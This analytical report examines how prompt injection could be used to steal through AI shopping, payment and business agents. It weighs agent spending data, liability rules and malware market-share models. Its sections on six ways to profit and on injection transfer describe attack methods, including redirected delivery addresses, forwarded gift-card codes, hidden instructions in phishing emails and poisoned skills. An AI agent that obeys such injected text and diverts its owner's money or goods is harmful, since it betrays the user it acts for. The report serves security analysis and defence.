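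An agent compromised by prompt injection might use one open mandate to approve carts at three shops before any of them replies, and so spend $360 despite a $120 limit. AP2 forbids this and tells developers to keep the decision away from the language model, but it says only that wallets, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping purchases. If they don't, the rule relies on the same agent that the attacker is trying to control.

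AP2 defines two limits for the cart, one on merchants and one on items, but neither restricts the delivery address. Unless the shop checks the address or a developer adds a further limit, a manipulated agent could perhaps buy the shoes the user asked for and have them sent to a thief. The thief would not need to run a shop, but he would need an address that the police couldn't trace to him.

A person who reviews the finished cart would probably notice a strange address or a second order, but she is less likely to notice a bad recommendation because she has not read what the agent read. Confirmation therefore works better against crude theft than against sellers who deliver something real but overpriced.

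### Mastercard's card for agents that don't ask

When Mastercard announced Agent Pay in 2025, it said that agents would not be completely free to make purchases. Investor.bg's *Mastercard дава способност на AI агенти да пазаруват онлайн вместо нас* reported that consumers would make the final decision on each purchase.

On 17 September 2026 the company introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without checking with its owner each time. Sataua reports that cardholders can cap the spending, restrict the agent to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. These controls are optional, so a user who wants convenience may leave the agent free to buy from any shop. Few shoppers say they would let an agent buy without asking them first. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, still presents each purchase to the user for final approval.

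According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard told investors on its third-quarter earnings call that it does not support one-time virtual card numbers as a solution and prefers Agent Pay's tokens. It regards virtual numbers as a stopgap chosen by payment processors. The new September card also seems to conflict with this position, unless it runs on Agent Pay's tokens, which would let the issuer see that an agent is paying.

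For an attacker, the main difference is when the owner sees the purchase. If she has to approve it first, a prompt injection has to produce a cart that looks right to her. When the agent can pay alone, the purchase only has to stay within the card's limits and pass the issuer's fraud checks, and the owner may not find out until she reads her statement.

### Who bears the loss

Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible if an agent made a wrong, fraudulent or unauthorized purchase. The company pointed to Verifiable Intent, its record of the cardholder's instructions, and said that customers would have the same protections as with any card purchase. It did not specify who would pay if an agent bought something outside the cardholder's instructions.

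A record can show whether the agent exceeded its instructions. If the limit was $120 and the charge is $300, the user has a strong case, and the company that let the payment through needs to explain why. The record is less useful when an attacker has kept within the limit. Lawyers writing on Mondaq give the example of a customer whose agent buys running shoes she would never have chosen, at a price within her budget. They think the outcome may depend on how she paid, what authority she gave the agent and the facts of the case. In the United States, Regulation E covers some consumer payments, while card network rules or a company's contracts may govern others.

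They also distinguish three situations that can look alike early in a dispute: the customer's agent may have misread her request, it may have obeyed a criminal, or a criminal's agent may have posed as hers. The existing rules best suit impersonation, which resembles ordinary card theft. When a criminal has manipulated the customer's real agent, she did authorize that agent, and the merchant can produce a signature to prove it.

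Signed mandates could therefore leave some victims worse off. Today a customer who denies making an online purchase often wins the dispute, because the shop has little proof that she made it. A mandate gives the shop that proof. She could still complain that the shoes never arrived or did not match their description, but the seller in the earlier example sent exactly what he had advertised.

AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the protocol does not cover dispute resolution. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an independent commentary, notes that the original specification included an illustrative table of who might be liable. The table treated an agent's wrong choice differently depending on whether the user had approved the choice.

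Who bears the loss from manipulated purchases will affect how hard companies try to stop these attacks. Issuers and merchants invest in fraud detection partly because they lose money when it fails. If the customer bears the loss because she signed a mandate, they have less reason to question a sudden run of orders from an unknown shoe seller, and the seller can stay in business for longer.

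## How much agents spend, and what a thief could take

A thief can take only the money that an agent spends or can reach. By late 2026 agents were spending very little, although the amount was growing fast. The first broad measure came from figures on agents that several companies published over the Black Friday weekend, 27 to 30 November, when online shops are busiest.

### The Black Friday weekend of 2026

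Stripe, a payment processor for online businesses, says more than 250 million people use its digital wallet, Link, which can also pay for what a person's agent buys. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link over one weekend. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same weekend in 2025.

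Link handles only some of the agent purchases that go through Stripe, as Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, pointed out in a statement reported in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). But even if all agent purchases through Stripe came to ten times the Link amount, they would be only 0.5% of the 2025 total.

Accertify screens online orders for fraud and handles chargebacks for shops. It processed 52.5 million transactions on Black Friday 2025 (Accertify, 2025). In 2026 it found orders placed by AI agents at 55% of the retailers it studied, but they made up far less than 1% of purchases, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coin-Turk.

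The other company, Forter, reports in *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) that agent orders from 26 to 30 November were 197 times their level in the previous year's peak season. Forter doesn't publish the number of orders in either year, so the total could still be very small. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly. A few expensive orders, such as travel bookings, pull the agent average up, and 72% of agent orders were under $200.

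The consulting firm Bain & Company estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, iProUP reports. By that estimate, an agent's average purchase is half the size of an ordinary one, but by Forter's figures it is more than twice the size. The two firms probably count different purchases, so $218 is only a rough guide to what a thief could take from one order.

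Black Friday was a record day for agents on Link, with spending 95% higher than on the previous Friday. But all online retail spending in the US more than tripled between the same two days, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe figures cited by Coin-Turk. The agents' share may therefore have fallen. The comparison is slightly unfair to agents, because travel made up over 40% of their spending on Link in a week before the sales (Inc. Russia, 2026), and Black Friday probably affects travel less than goods.

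Daily agent spending through Link rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, according to Inc. Russia. But agents are still rare on some very large services. Agents placed only about 500 of the roughly 320 million trips and orders that Uber handled in the last week of October.

Much larger figures for "AI shopping" usually include people who only asked for advice. Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales during the week of Black Friday, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. If a shopper asks a chatbot which television to buy and then pays for it herself, the sale may count towards this total even though no agent had the power to pay.

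Agents also pay each other and other software in cryptocurrency. Allium, a blockchain data company, counted 68.3 million such payments in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents per payment and $40,000 a day. A thief who diverted 1% of these payments throughout that quarter would have made $37,000.

### A forecast with the wrong unit

According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), the research firm eMarketer forecasts that purchases agents complete from start to finish will be worth $1.44 billion in the US in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion in 2030.

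The last figure cannot be right as printed, because it would require growth of more than a thousandfold in two years. If sales instead kept growing at 11% a year, as in the earlier years of the forecast, they would reach

1.76 × 1.11² ≈ 2.17

so all four numbers should have the same unit. The obvious correction is to change "trillion" to "billion", but the error may be in the other three figures. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) forecasts that all AI-driven commerce in the US will grow from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion in 2030, or from roughly 3% to 15% of online sales. This implies total online sales of about $1.5 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2030, close to Digiday's numbers if all of them are in trillions. Digiday's series therefore looks like a forecast for the whole of US e-commerce under the wrong label. Steady growth of 11% would also suit a mature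 market much better than agent shopping. If so, even the modest $1.44 billion for 2026 does not measure what agents buy.

### How many people let an agent pay

Meta's Muse, a free personal agent introduced in September 2026, had more than 10 million active users in November, according to Enter.co (2026). It placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw in the week before Cyber Monday, compared with 19% for xAI's Grok and 18% for ChatGPT. Most Muse users evidently bought little or nothing through it. Even if they had placed all $20 million of Link's orders that weekend, they would have spent an average of $2.

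OpenAI opened its ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November to a limited group of US customers on its Pro plan, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). OpenAI's "dots" agents can use the wallet, but ordinary ChatGPT conversations can't. The number of people with access is not public.

Surveys suggest that people are much more willing to take an agent's advice than to let it pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a poll for Visa in which more than half of adults had used AI for shopping, but fewer than a quarter trusted it to handle a payment. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that the National Retail Federation, a trade group, found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their Black Friday weekend shopping.

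| Behaviour or attitude | Share of respondents | Survey by |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI for at least one shopping task | 54% | Visa |
| Trust AI to handle payments for them | 23% | Visa |
| Have let an agent buy something | 8% | Accertify |
| Would probably let an agent buy without their review | 31% | Okta |
| Would let AI buy gifts without their review | 9% | Zeta |

Salesforce also says about 8% of shoppers have bought something through an agent, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. That share includes shoppers who have done so only once, so agents could still be making far less than 1% of all purchases.

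Okta's 31% looks high beside Visa's 23%, because letting an agent make an unreviewed purchase should require more trust than letting it make a payment in general. But the surveys used different questions, and Okta asked people to predict their own behaviour. Okta's results for early adopters matter more to a thief, because those people are the most likely to have an agent. Digiday reports that 62% of them would let an agent complete a purchase without checking it.

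### What the owner still approves

Most wallets for agents do not yet allow unsupervised purchases. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that Link asks the owner to approve each request before giving the agent a single-use card or token. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) adds that the card is valid only for the approved purchase. Stripe plans to let users set spending limits and skip the approval. ChatGPT Wallet also requires confirmation, for instance with a fingerprint, and OpenAI similarly plans to loosen this requirement.

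Walmart announced in October that customers could let an agent spend up to a fixed amount, such as $50, $100 or $200. By default, customers still approve every purchase, and Walmart may ask for approval even below the limit.

These controls protect only people who use them. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through shops' ordinary web pages, up from 15% in early September. The rest used a commerce protocol such as OpenAI's. Much of the change came from Muse, which fills in a shop's forms as a person would. A thief can reach much more money if an agent checking out this way uses an ordinary card saved in the browser instead of a single-use Link card.

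Some shops block agents or don't let them buy, which also keeps thieves from using them to make purchases there. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse and Grok, and that Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy. Digiday notes that Amazon is reportedly reconsidering its ban on Muse, so such blocks may not last.

### Six ways to profit from a shopping agent

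Suppose a thief had found wording that some shopping agents obey. If it had affected one in every 1,000 of Link's agent orders that weekend, he would have influenced 92 orders, worth about $20,000 at the order size Forter reports. How much he could keep would depend on what he had the agents do. Few cases have been recorded, so the table gives estimates based on how each kind of payment or access works.

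| Method | Loss for each victim | Can the victim recover the money? | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shop | The price of one order | Usually, by a chargeback | Yes, when nothing arrives |
| Steered choice of seller | An overpriced or poor product | Seldom | Probably not |
| Goods for resale | The price of one order, perhaps a large one | Often, but the shop may contest it | Yes, from a receipt or statement |
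| Gift cards | Up to the agent's spending limit | Sometimes | Yes, but perhaps after the thief has used the code |
| Crypto transfer | Up to the wallet's balance | Almost never | Yes, but too late |
| Use of a signed-in browser | Whatever the open accounts allow | Depends on the account | Perhaps not for some time |

A fake shop takes orders and sends nothing. Hidden instructions could lead agents to it, but a very low price might work just as well. The shop needs an account with a payment processor, which can hold back a new seller's money. If the processor holds the money for two weeks and customers start to complain after one, the thief may never be paid.

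A dishonest seller who ships real goods, like the shoe seller in the earlier example, runs less risk but keeps only his profit margin. If steering an agent towards his product earns him an extra 20% on a $218 order, or about $44, he needs five times as many orders as a fake shop to make the same amount.

A thief's victims would have trouble telling manipulation from an ordinary mistake. Wahba reports that Visa had 22 agents each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and that only 57% of the trips ended with something suitable. According to NDTV Profit, more than half of the failures were purchases that did not match what the customer had asked for. An owner who receives the wrong television is therefore likely to blame the agent.

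The seller's web page may not look suspicious either, because honest companies also write for agents. In a Gartner survey of senior marketing leaders cited by Digiday, 61% had adapted their content to make it easier for machines to interpret, and 39% had tailored product information, prices or offers to decisions made by machines. A hidden command to ignore other sellers is clearly an attack, but a description that exaggerates in a way that models respond to may just be advertising.

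A thief who wants goods to resell needs an agent to order something valuable and send it to an address he controls. An expensive laptop might stand out, since only 10% of the agent orders that Forter analysed were above $500. The owner would also have to miss the unfamiliar address. In ChatGPT Wallet, the user checks the products, the amount and the card, and the agent gives the shop the delivery address. If the confirmation screen does not also show that address, a manipulated agent could change it without altering anything the user checks.

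Gift cards avoid the delivery problem because the shop emails a code, often within minutes. An agent that can read its owner's email could forward the code to the thief. If he sold a $200 card for three quarters of its value, he would make $150. Shops know criminals like gift cards, so they are more likely to delay or reject orders for them. Wallet providers could also block agents from buying them, which would inconvenience few people.

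For methods that involve a card payment, the thief's profit depends partly on who bears the loss. NDTV Profit reports that American Express protects customers against some charges caused by an agent's errors. Stripe offers free protection for certain agent purchases, but the examples Exame gives are accidental damage, loss of the product and a later fall in its price, none of which involves a manipulated agent. Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, and Target's treat an agent's purchases as authorized by the shopper. Victims could still complain to their banks, but these terms give the shops an argument against refunding them.

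### Crypto wallets under an agent's control

A crypto transfer is the simplest way for a thief to cash out, but most agents have no cryptocurrency to steal. Coin-Turk reports that Lincoln Murr, who heads AI products at Coinbase, considers the lack of funded wallets the biggest barrier to agent payments.

Agents with larger balances have already lost money. Freysa, released in November 2024, was a public game in which an agent had a wallet and instructions never to give the money away. Players paid for each message they sent to it. After 481 failed attempts, one player typed a prompt injection directly into the chat that got the agent to treat its function for paying out money as one for receiving it, and won about $47,000. The game's developers had invited people to try, so this was not a theft, but it showed that text alone could empty an agent's wallet.

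In March 2025 an intruder took about $106,000 in cryptocurrency from AIXBT, an agent that posts about crypto markets on X. The intruder got into the dashboard that the agent's operators used to control it and queued instructions to send the money. This was an ordinary account takeover. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it, because the instructions came through the operators' controls.

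The larger loss therefore came from an ordinary break-in. Counting it as an attack on AI would overstate the danger of prompt injection, though it shows that a well-funded agent can attract thieves. Unlike a criminal who plants text on a web page, the Freysa player could be sure the agent would read each message and could learn from earlier failed attempts.

### Browsers that are already signed in

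When someone signs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the person signed in. A thief who copies the cookie can often use the account without a password. He can also leave the cookie in place and have the browser's agent act for him. The requests then come from the customer's usual computer, which makes the theft harder to detect.

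*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that researchers at Manifold Security demonstrated on Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that lets a model operate the browser. The extension offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check whether a person had clicked, so another extension could imitate a click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on a setting that lets Claude act without asking, this happened silently.

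The flaw was in the extension's ordinary code. To exploit it, a thief would first have to persuade the victim to install a malicious extension, and someone who can do that may not need the agent, as with malware on a developer's laptop.

A browser signed in to a bank could expose far more than a $218 order. Inc. Russia reports that JPMorgan Chase has forbidden outside agents to sign in with customers' credentials, and that from 24 November Wells Fargo's terms make customers responsible for the actions of agents they have authorized. JPMorgan's ban could reduce theft if the bank can recognize agents. Wells Fargo's terms mainly decide who pays for the theft, though they could also make customers more careful about what they connect.

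### Agents that pay a company's bills

Companies make larger payments than shoppers do, and some now let agents handle them. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026) describes a service that lets an agent pay invoices, move money between accounts and convert currencies. The company chooses which accounts the agent can use and when a person must approve a payment.

An agent with these powers could make invoice fraud much easier, because it could send the money itself and the thief would not have to deceive an employee. One false invoice for $20,000 would be worth as much as the 92 shopping orders in the earlier example, though the thief would still need a money mule.

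Human approval is also more practical for invoices than for shopping, because a small company may pay only a few invoices a day. The founder of Kubrio, a platform where children make films and games, is its only employee and runs the business with agents. He plans to have an agent pay contractors, but he will still approve every payment. A thief's invoice would then have to convince him too, as in the invoice fraud that companies already face.

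## How many targets a platform needs before criminals attack it

Few agents can spend money yet, and criminals may leave them alone until more can. The usual precedent is Apple's Macs. Criminals wrote very little malware for Macs in the 2000s, and many security specialists thought this was because so few people owned one. If they were right, there should be some market share at which Macs become worth attacking, and there might be a similar threshold for agents.

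### O'Donnell's threshold for Macs

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to estimate that share. He considered a criminal who has to choose between writing malware for Macs and writing it for all other computers, most of which ran Windows. Andy Greenberg explained the model in a 2012 Forbes article, which MacSurfer reproduces. It rests on some simple assumptions:

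- everyone without a Mac runs antivirus software, which stops 80% of new malware;
- no Mac owner runs any;
- every infected computer is worth the same to the criminal.

Let f be the share of computers that are not Macs and v the value of one victim. The criminal has no reason to prefer either group when

(1 − 0.8)fv = (1 − f)v

The value v cancels out, which leaves 0.2f = 1 − f, so f = 5/6. Macs become the better target once their share passes one sixth, or about 16.7%. At that share, a group of 600 computers would have 100 Macs and 500 non-Macs. Antivirus software would protect 400 of the non-Macs and leave 100 open to attack, the same as the number of Macs.

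The same steps work for any level of protection. If defences on the larger platform stop a share a of attacks, the threshold for the smaller platform is

m* = (1 − a)/(2 − a)

With no antivirus software at all, m* is 50%, and the criminal simply attacks the bigger platform. With a = 0.93 it is 6.5%. Better protection on Windows therefore makes Macs more attractive, even if nothing about Macs changes. (Computerwoche has O'Donnell putting the threshold at about 6% for a detection rate of 90%, but the formula gives 9.1%.)

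Victims are rarely worth the same. If a victim on the smaller platform is worth r times as much as one on the larger, the threshold becomes

m* = (1 − a)/(1 − a + r)

| Attacks stopped on the larger platform | Threshold if a minority victim is worth a tenth as much | Worth the same | Worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| 93% | 41.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.7% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

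Criminals might therefore attack a small group of people whose agents hold publishing tokens or cryptocurrency long before they attack a much larger group whose copilots can only read meeting notes.

If the smaller platform's own defences stop a share b of attacks, r(1 − b) replaces r in the formula and the threshold rises. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) gives an example, credited to O'Donnell, in which Macs have 4% of the market and stop 80% of attacks, while Windows has 85% of the market. Criminals would then prefer Windows unless it stopped more than 99% of attacks.

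### Flashback arrived early

By April 2012 a trojan called Flashback had infected around 700,000 Macs according to the USENIX magazine ;login: (2012), or more than 650,000 according to The Conversation. Macs had about 11% of the market, so by O'Donnell's calculation their owners should have stayed safe for some time.

O'Donnell told Greenberg that the criminals were acting rationally. Antivirus software had become better than O'Donnell had assumed, which lowered the threshold. In a test that March, the weakest product detected 93.1% of 300,000 malware samples. Greenberg put 93% into the equation, got a market share threshold of 6.5%, and noted that Apple had passed it years before.

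With this repair, criminals would have attacked years later than the model predicts. The best product in the same test detected 99.7% of the samples, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. If the threshold can be anywhere between 0.3% and 16.7%, the model is compatible with almost any date for the first big attack. The test may also have been easier than real life. O'Donnell's 80% referred to new malware, and criminals can check a new program against antivirus products before releasing it.

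Estimates of the Mac's market share also vary. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* cites an estimate that Macs made up 9.7% of computers sold at the end of 2010. A count of visitors to popular websites in February 2011 put their share at between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* gives roughly 7% worldwide. For a gang that infects American websites, the American share is the relevant one, and it might have reached even the original threshold while the worldwide share was far below it.

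Flashback also benefited from an unusual delay. It exploited a flaw in Java, a system for running programs inside web pages. Oracle, which owns Java, had already released a fix, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and took another 48 days to fix it. Because the outbreak depended on that delay, it is weak evidence that Macs had reached any particular threshold.

Nor did a surge of Mac malware follow. MacDailyNews (2015), a site that favours Apple, quotes the security analyst Rich Mogull as saying that all the Mac malware ever seen amounted to less than an hour's worth of Windows malware. Counts like this exaggerate the difference, because criminals who attack Windows produce huge numbers of slightly altered copies to get past antivirus software. Even so, three years after Flashback most criminals were evidently still targeting Windows.

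### Tools, skills and easier victims

O'Donnell acknowledged to Greenberg that he had simplified his model for clarity. It leaves out the effort malware writers would need to learn to program for a new operating system. It also excludes targeted attacks and treats all computers as equally valuable, although a machine that controls Iranian centrifuges is worth more than a home PC.

The effort of switching to a new system probably explains much of the delay. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that writing malware for a new system is an investment in skills and software. Criminals who attacked Windows already had tools, markets for buying and selling malware, and services for spreading it. Antti Tikkanen of the security company F-Secure added that Mac malware had no real market, so each attacker had to build his own.

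But a criminal can keep attacking Windows and add Macs as soon as the extra income covers the extra cost. Suppose he can reach 10 million computers, 5% of them are Macs, and he infects 1% of those. If each infected Mac earns him a dollar, he makes $5,000. That would easily pay for a ready-made kit, but not for several months of a programmer's work.

*Is Mac under a virus attack?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011) reports that such a kit went on sale in 2011 for $1,000, and that a criminal with limited programming skills could use it to make Mac malware. The previous autumn, the security company Sophos was seeing one or two attacks on Macs a week, compared with tens of thousands a day on Windows. The kit did not create an industry, and Tikkanen made his remark about the missing market a year later.

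By then, Android phones were a better option than Macs for criminals looking for a second platform. A columnist at SecurityWeek objected in 2011 that O'Donnell had considered only desktop computers. About 50 million Macs were in use, but manufacturers had sold more than 67 million Android phones in 2010 alone. The columnist also noted that antivirus companies, which sold protection against malware, had been wrongly predicting a wave of Mac malware since at least 2005.

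Criminals who target Macs now have the suppliers they once lacked. AMOS, the data-stealing program that investigators found a Cursor agent had run, is made for Macs, and its sellers have rented it to other criminals since 2023. It looks for browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, so one infected Mac can be worth far more than a computer that only sends spam. The Mac's market share has also grown since 2012. It is difficult to say how much market share, the value of each victim and ready-made tools have each contributed to attacks on Macs.

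### Android and the iPhone

Phones should be a cleaner test, because both main systems are large. By Arce's figures, Android ran on 41% of smartphones and tablets in 2016, and Apple's iOS on 32%. Criminals have concentrated heavily on Android, whereas we would expect a fairly even split if market share were all that mattered.

Android's openness could also explain why it has more malware than the iPhone. Android lets people install apps from outside the official store, whereas Apple has traditionally screened nearly all iPhone software. But Android is also the larger system, and it runs on many cheap phones that get updates late or never. Openness and size would each lead to more malware on Android, so comparing the two systems cannot show which matters more.

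The blogger lucavauda reports in *Failure got cheap* that one buyer offers up to $7 million for a complete method of breaking into an iPhone and up to $5 million for Android. The gap may mean that iPhones are harder to attack or that buyers are more interested in the people who own them, so prices for undiscovered flaws don't settle the question either. Ordinary thieves rarely need attacks this expensive, because a way to get a malicious app onto the phone is enough for them.

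O'Donnell doubted that his model would carry over from computers to phones, because a criminal gains different things from each. The same doubt applies to agents, which vary much more than phones do in what they can access.

### When users can change platforms

O'Donnell treated market share as fixed, but in Arce's model users can respond to malware by switching platforms. They prefer a platform that many others use, partly because it has more software, but they get nothing from it if malware compromises their computer. Criminals also prefer the popular platform, because malware can spread from one user to the next.

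When neither side can gain by switching, the shares satisfy

s/(1 − s) = √((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where s is the share of the first platform, and p and q are the fractions of attacks that the first and second platforms stop. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on the first and 40% of the time on the second, the ratio under the root is 4, so the first platform has twice as many users.

A platform that improves its security therefore attracts a larger share of the malware, because it gains users, who attract criminals. The same could in principle happen to a company whose agent became known as the safest.

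Arce's argument is purely theoretical, and it fits his own market figures badly. He puts Windows at about 91% of personal computers and Macs at 7.5%, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. If security alone explained that ratio, attacks on Macs would have to succeed about 147 times as often as attacks on Windows. Price, habit and available software evidently matter far more to buyers. Other factors probably outweigh security in the choice of agents too, since an employee usually gets Copilot because the company already uses Microsoft's office programs.

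### Mass attacks and chosen victims

Market share matters mainly to criminals who attack everyone. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* shows how many more people mass attacks can reach than targeted ones. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, an attacker with the same budget who spent an hour of minimum-wage labor on each victim could attack only 386 people.

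An attacker who targets people individually would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per person to match the spammer. Personal details help, but not nearly that much. In one experiment, they raised the success rate of phishing emails from 16% to 72%. The attacker therefore has to pick unusually valuable victims, who are scarce. According to Herley's abstract, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

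An attacker who has found such a victim will learn whatever system the victim uses. In the same year as Flashback, attackers used another Mac trojan, SabPub, to spy on selected people, as ;login: describes. Likewise, rarity alone does not protect an agent at a company that handles large payments.

Language models could make it cheap enough to tailor mass attacks to each target. In Herley's spam example, tailoring makes sense only if it adds less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. Even the planted news item in the trading experiment, at just under a cent, may have cost hundreds of times that. But a campaign that earns more per email can spend more on each one. lucavauda argues that once the cost of an attempt falls a thousandfold, the number of attempts matters more than the choice of target. That is plausible for the attack itself, but the argument applies less to an attacker who still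 needs a money mule for each theft.

People who take unusual risks can be safe from mass attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, explains why. An attack on a whole population pays only if

(1 − P) × Σ pᵢGᵢ > C

where P is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is the gain from that user, and C is the cost of attacking everyone. The sum includes all the careful users who yield nothing. If they outnumber the careless ones by enough, the attack loses money and the careless escape too.

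The paper illustrates this with dogs' names used as passwords. If 1% of customers use their dog's name, and an attacker can automatically discover 1% of dogs' names and 1% of bank usernames, he can get into only one account in a million. Someone who lets an agent spend without asking may currently have the same protection, but would lose it if many others did the same, even if their own agent hadn't changed.

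Competition between criminals can lower the threshold for a new platform. Florêncio and Herley note that when several attackers break into the same account, they have to share what is in it. If ten gangs compete equally for Windows victims and nobody attacks Macs, a gang that moves to Macs has them to itself. In O'Donnell's model, this has the same effect as making each Mac owner worth ten times as much, which lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 2.0%.

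On the other hand, criminals may ignore a working attack because an easier one earns just as much. Researchers found a way to use stolen European bank cards without the PIN, but Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to bother while European shops still accepted American cards that had no PIN. Criminals could likewise have little reason to use prompt injection as long as ordinary phishing works.

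### What counts as a platform for agents

Mac malware is written for an operating system, so O'Donnell only had to count Macs. It is less clear what to count for agents, because the platform could be the language model, the product built around it, or the service the product connects to.

The model largely determines whether an injection works once the agent has read it. A few companies make the models used in many products. Anthropic's models, for example, powered Cline's issue-sorting agent, Claude Code and the Chrome extension described earlier. If the same wording worked on a model in every product that used it, a criminal could count the users of all those products as a single market.

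The product determines which outside text reaches the model and what the agent can do in response. EchoLeak, for example, relied on gaps in Microsoft's own software, which another company's assistant might not have even if it ran on the same model. Some products are popular enough to be platforms on their own. Meta's Muse placed over half of the agent orders that Forter counted in one week, so a thief interested in shopping agents could target only Muse.

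The service an agent connects to determines what there is to steal. A thief who wants GitHub tokens doesn't care which agent holds them, and one GitHub issue may reach agents from several makers. Shared formats such as AGENTS.md can also expose different makers' agents to the same attack, because many coding agents look for the same file.

An attacker needs the right combination of all three. The useful measure is *target density*: the share of people reached by an attacker's text who run a suitable agent with the authority the attacker wants, and whose agent reads the text. Suppose 10,000 people receive an email:

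1. 1,000 of them use an agent.
2. 300 of those agents read incoming mail.
3. 60 of the 300 can also use the kind of account the attacker wants.

The target density is 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. If the injection works only on one company's models, and half of the agents use those models, the density falls to 0.3%. An injection that works on every model would double the number of possible victims, even if nobody else adopted an agent.

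Differences between tools reduce density less than one might expect. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that an agent's input already contains a description of its tools. An injection can ask for a message to be forwarded and leave the model to find the right tool. Giving the tools unusual names is therefore unlikely to work as well as the defence mentioned in Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, which moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker can't reuse one attack everywhere.

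Permissions are a firmer obstacle, because no wording can make an agent send email if it has no tool for doing so. Two companies may use the same product and model, but only one may have given its agent the authority a thief needs, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

O'Donnell's criminal also had to choose between platforms, but someone who writes injections may not have to. A phishing email can contain an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for any agent that opens it. The instructions add almost nothing to the cost of sending, so they could be worth including even when agents are rare. However, a filter that looks for injections might block an email that would have fooled a person.

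### Whether one injection works on many models

Hofer and colleagues tested how well injections carry over from one situation to another, using simulated agents for office work, banking, travel and team chat. In their most effective method, one language model writes injections and a second scores how far the target agent follows them. The software discards weak versions, develops the better ones and repeats the process.

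Injections written to work across a range of tasks also worked on new tasks and in new fields, but they transferred less easily between models. The method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. Injections developed on such small models did not work on OpenAI's GPT-5. When the researchers developed injections against GPT-5 itself, about 5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of four attempts succeeded in 30% of cases.

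This is a barrier for criminals who want to practise privately on their own computers. The barrier is lower for those willing to open an OpenAI account and practise on the real model, though OpenAI could notice thousands of strange requests and close the account.

The public competition described earlier compared many more models, 13 in total. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against them. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

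Injections that beat the more resistant models tended to work on other models too, while most that beat weak models did not. The organizers published 95 injections that worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model. A criminal who wanted to attack many models would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one. The results may overstate how easily attacks carry over to other models unchanged, because competitors could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The makers have since replaced many of these models, and they received the successful attacks on their own models to help them improve.

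Such differences in resistance can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose that an agent's owner is worth ten times as much to a criminal as an ordinary victim, and that the criminal's usual attack works on 20% of ordinary victims. O'Donnell's formula then gives a threshold of 19% if injections succeed as often as they did against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 80% if they succeed as often as they did against Claude Opus 4.5. One improvement in a widely used model could therefore remove the incentive to attack millions of agents, although the competition's rates are not forecasts for real crime.

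Other experiments had mixed results on whether attacks can be reused. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier competition, found "high transferability and universality" among successful attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attack trained on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and tested on five other models. It concludes that attackers can reuse the same text in different deployments, but that the agent may then do its user's task less well. A mass attack might therefore be easier to notice than one made for a single purpose.

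Attacks that poison skills, the bundles of instructions people install in their agents, seem to depend less on which model the agent uses. In *SkillJect* (2026), researchers presented a malicious script as a step the agent had to run before starting the job. Skills prepared using one model also worked on others, which the researchers attribute mainly to agents following a skill's normal steps. When they tried each poisoned skill on 20 further tasks, the attack succeeded less often than on the original task.

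*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) similarly concludes that attacks that spread their instructions across multiple skills exploit how agents operate rather than the quirks of one model. A cruder version that put the commands in a skill file never succeeded because the agents did not read that file.

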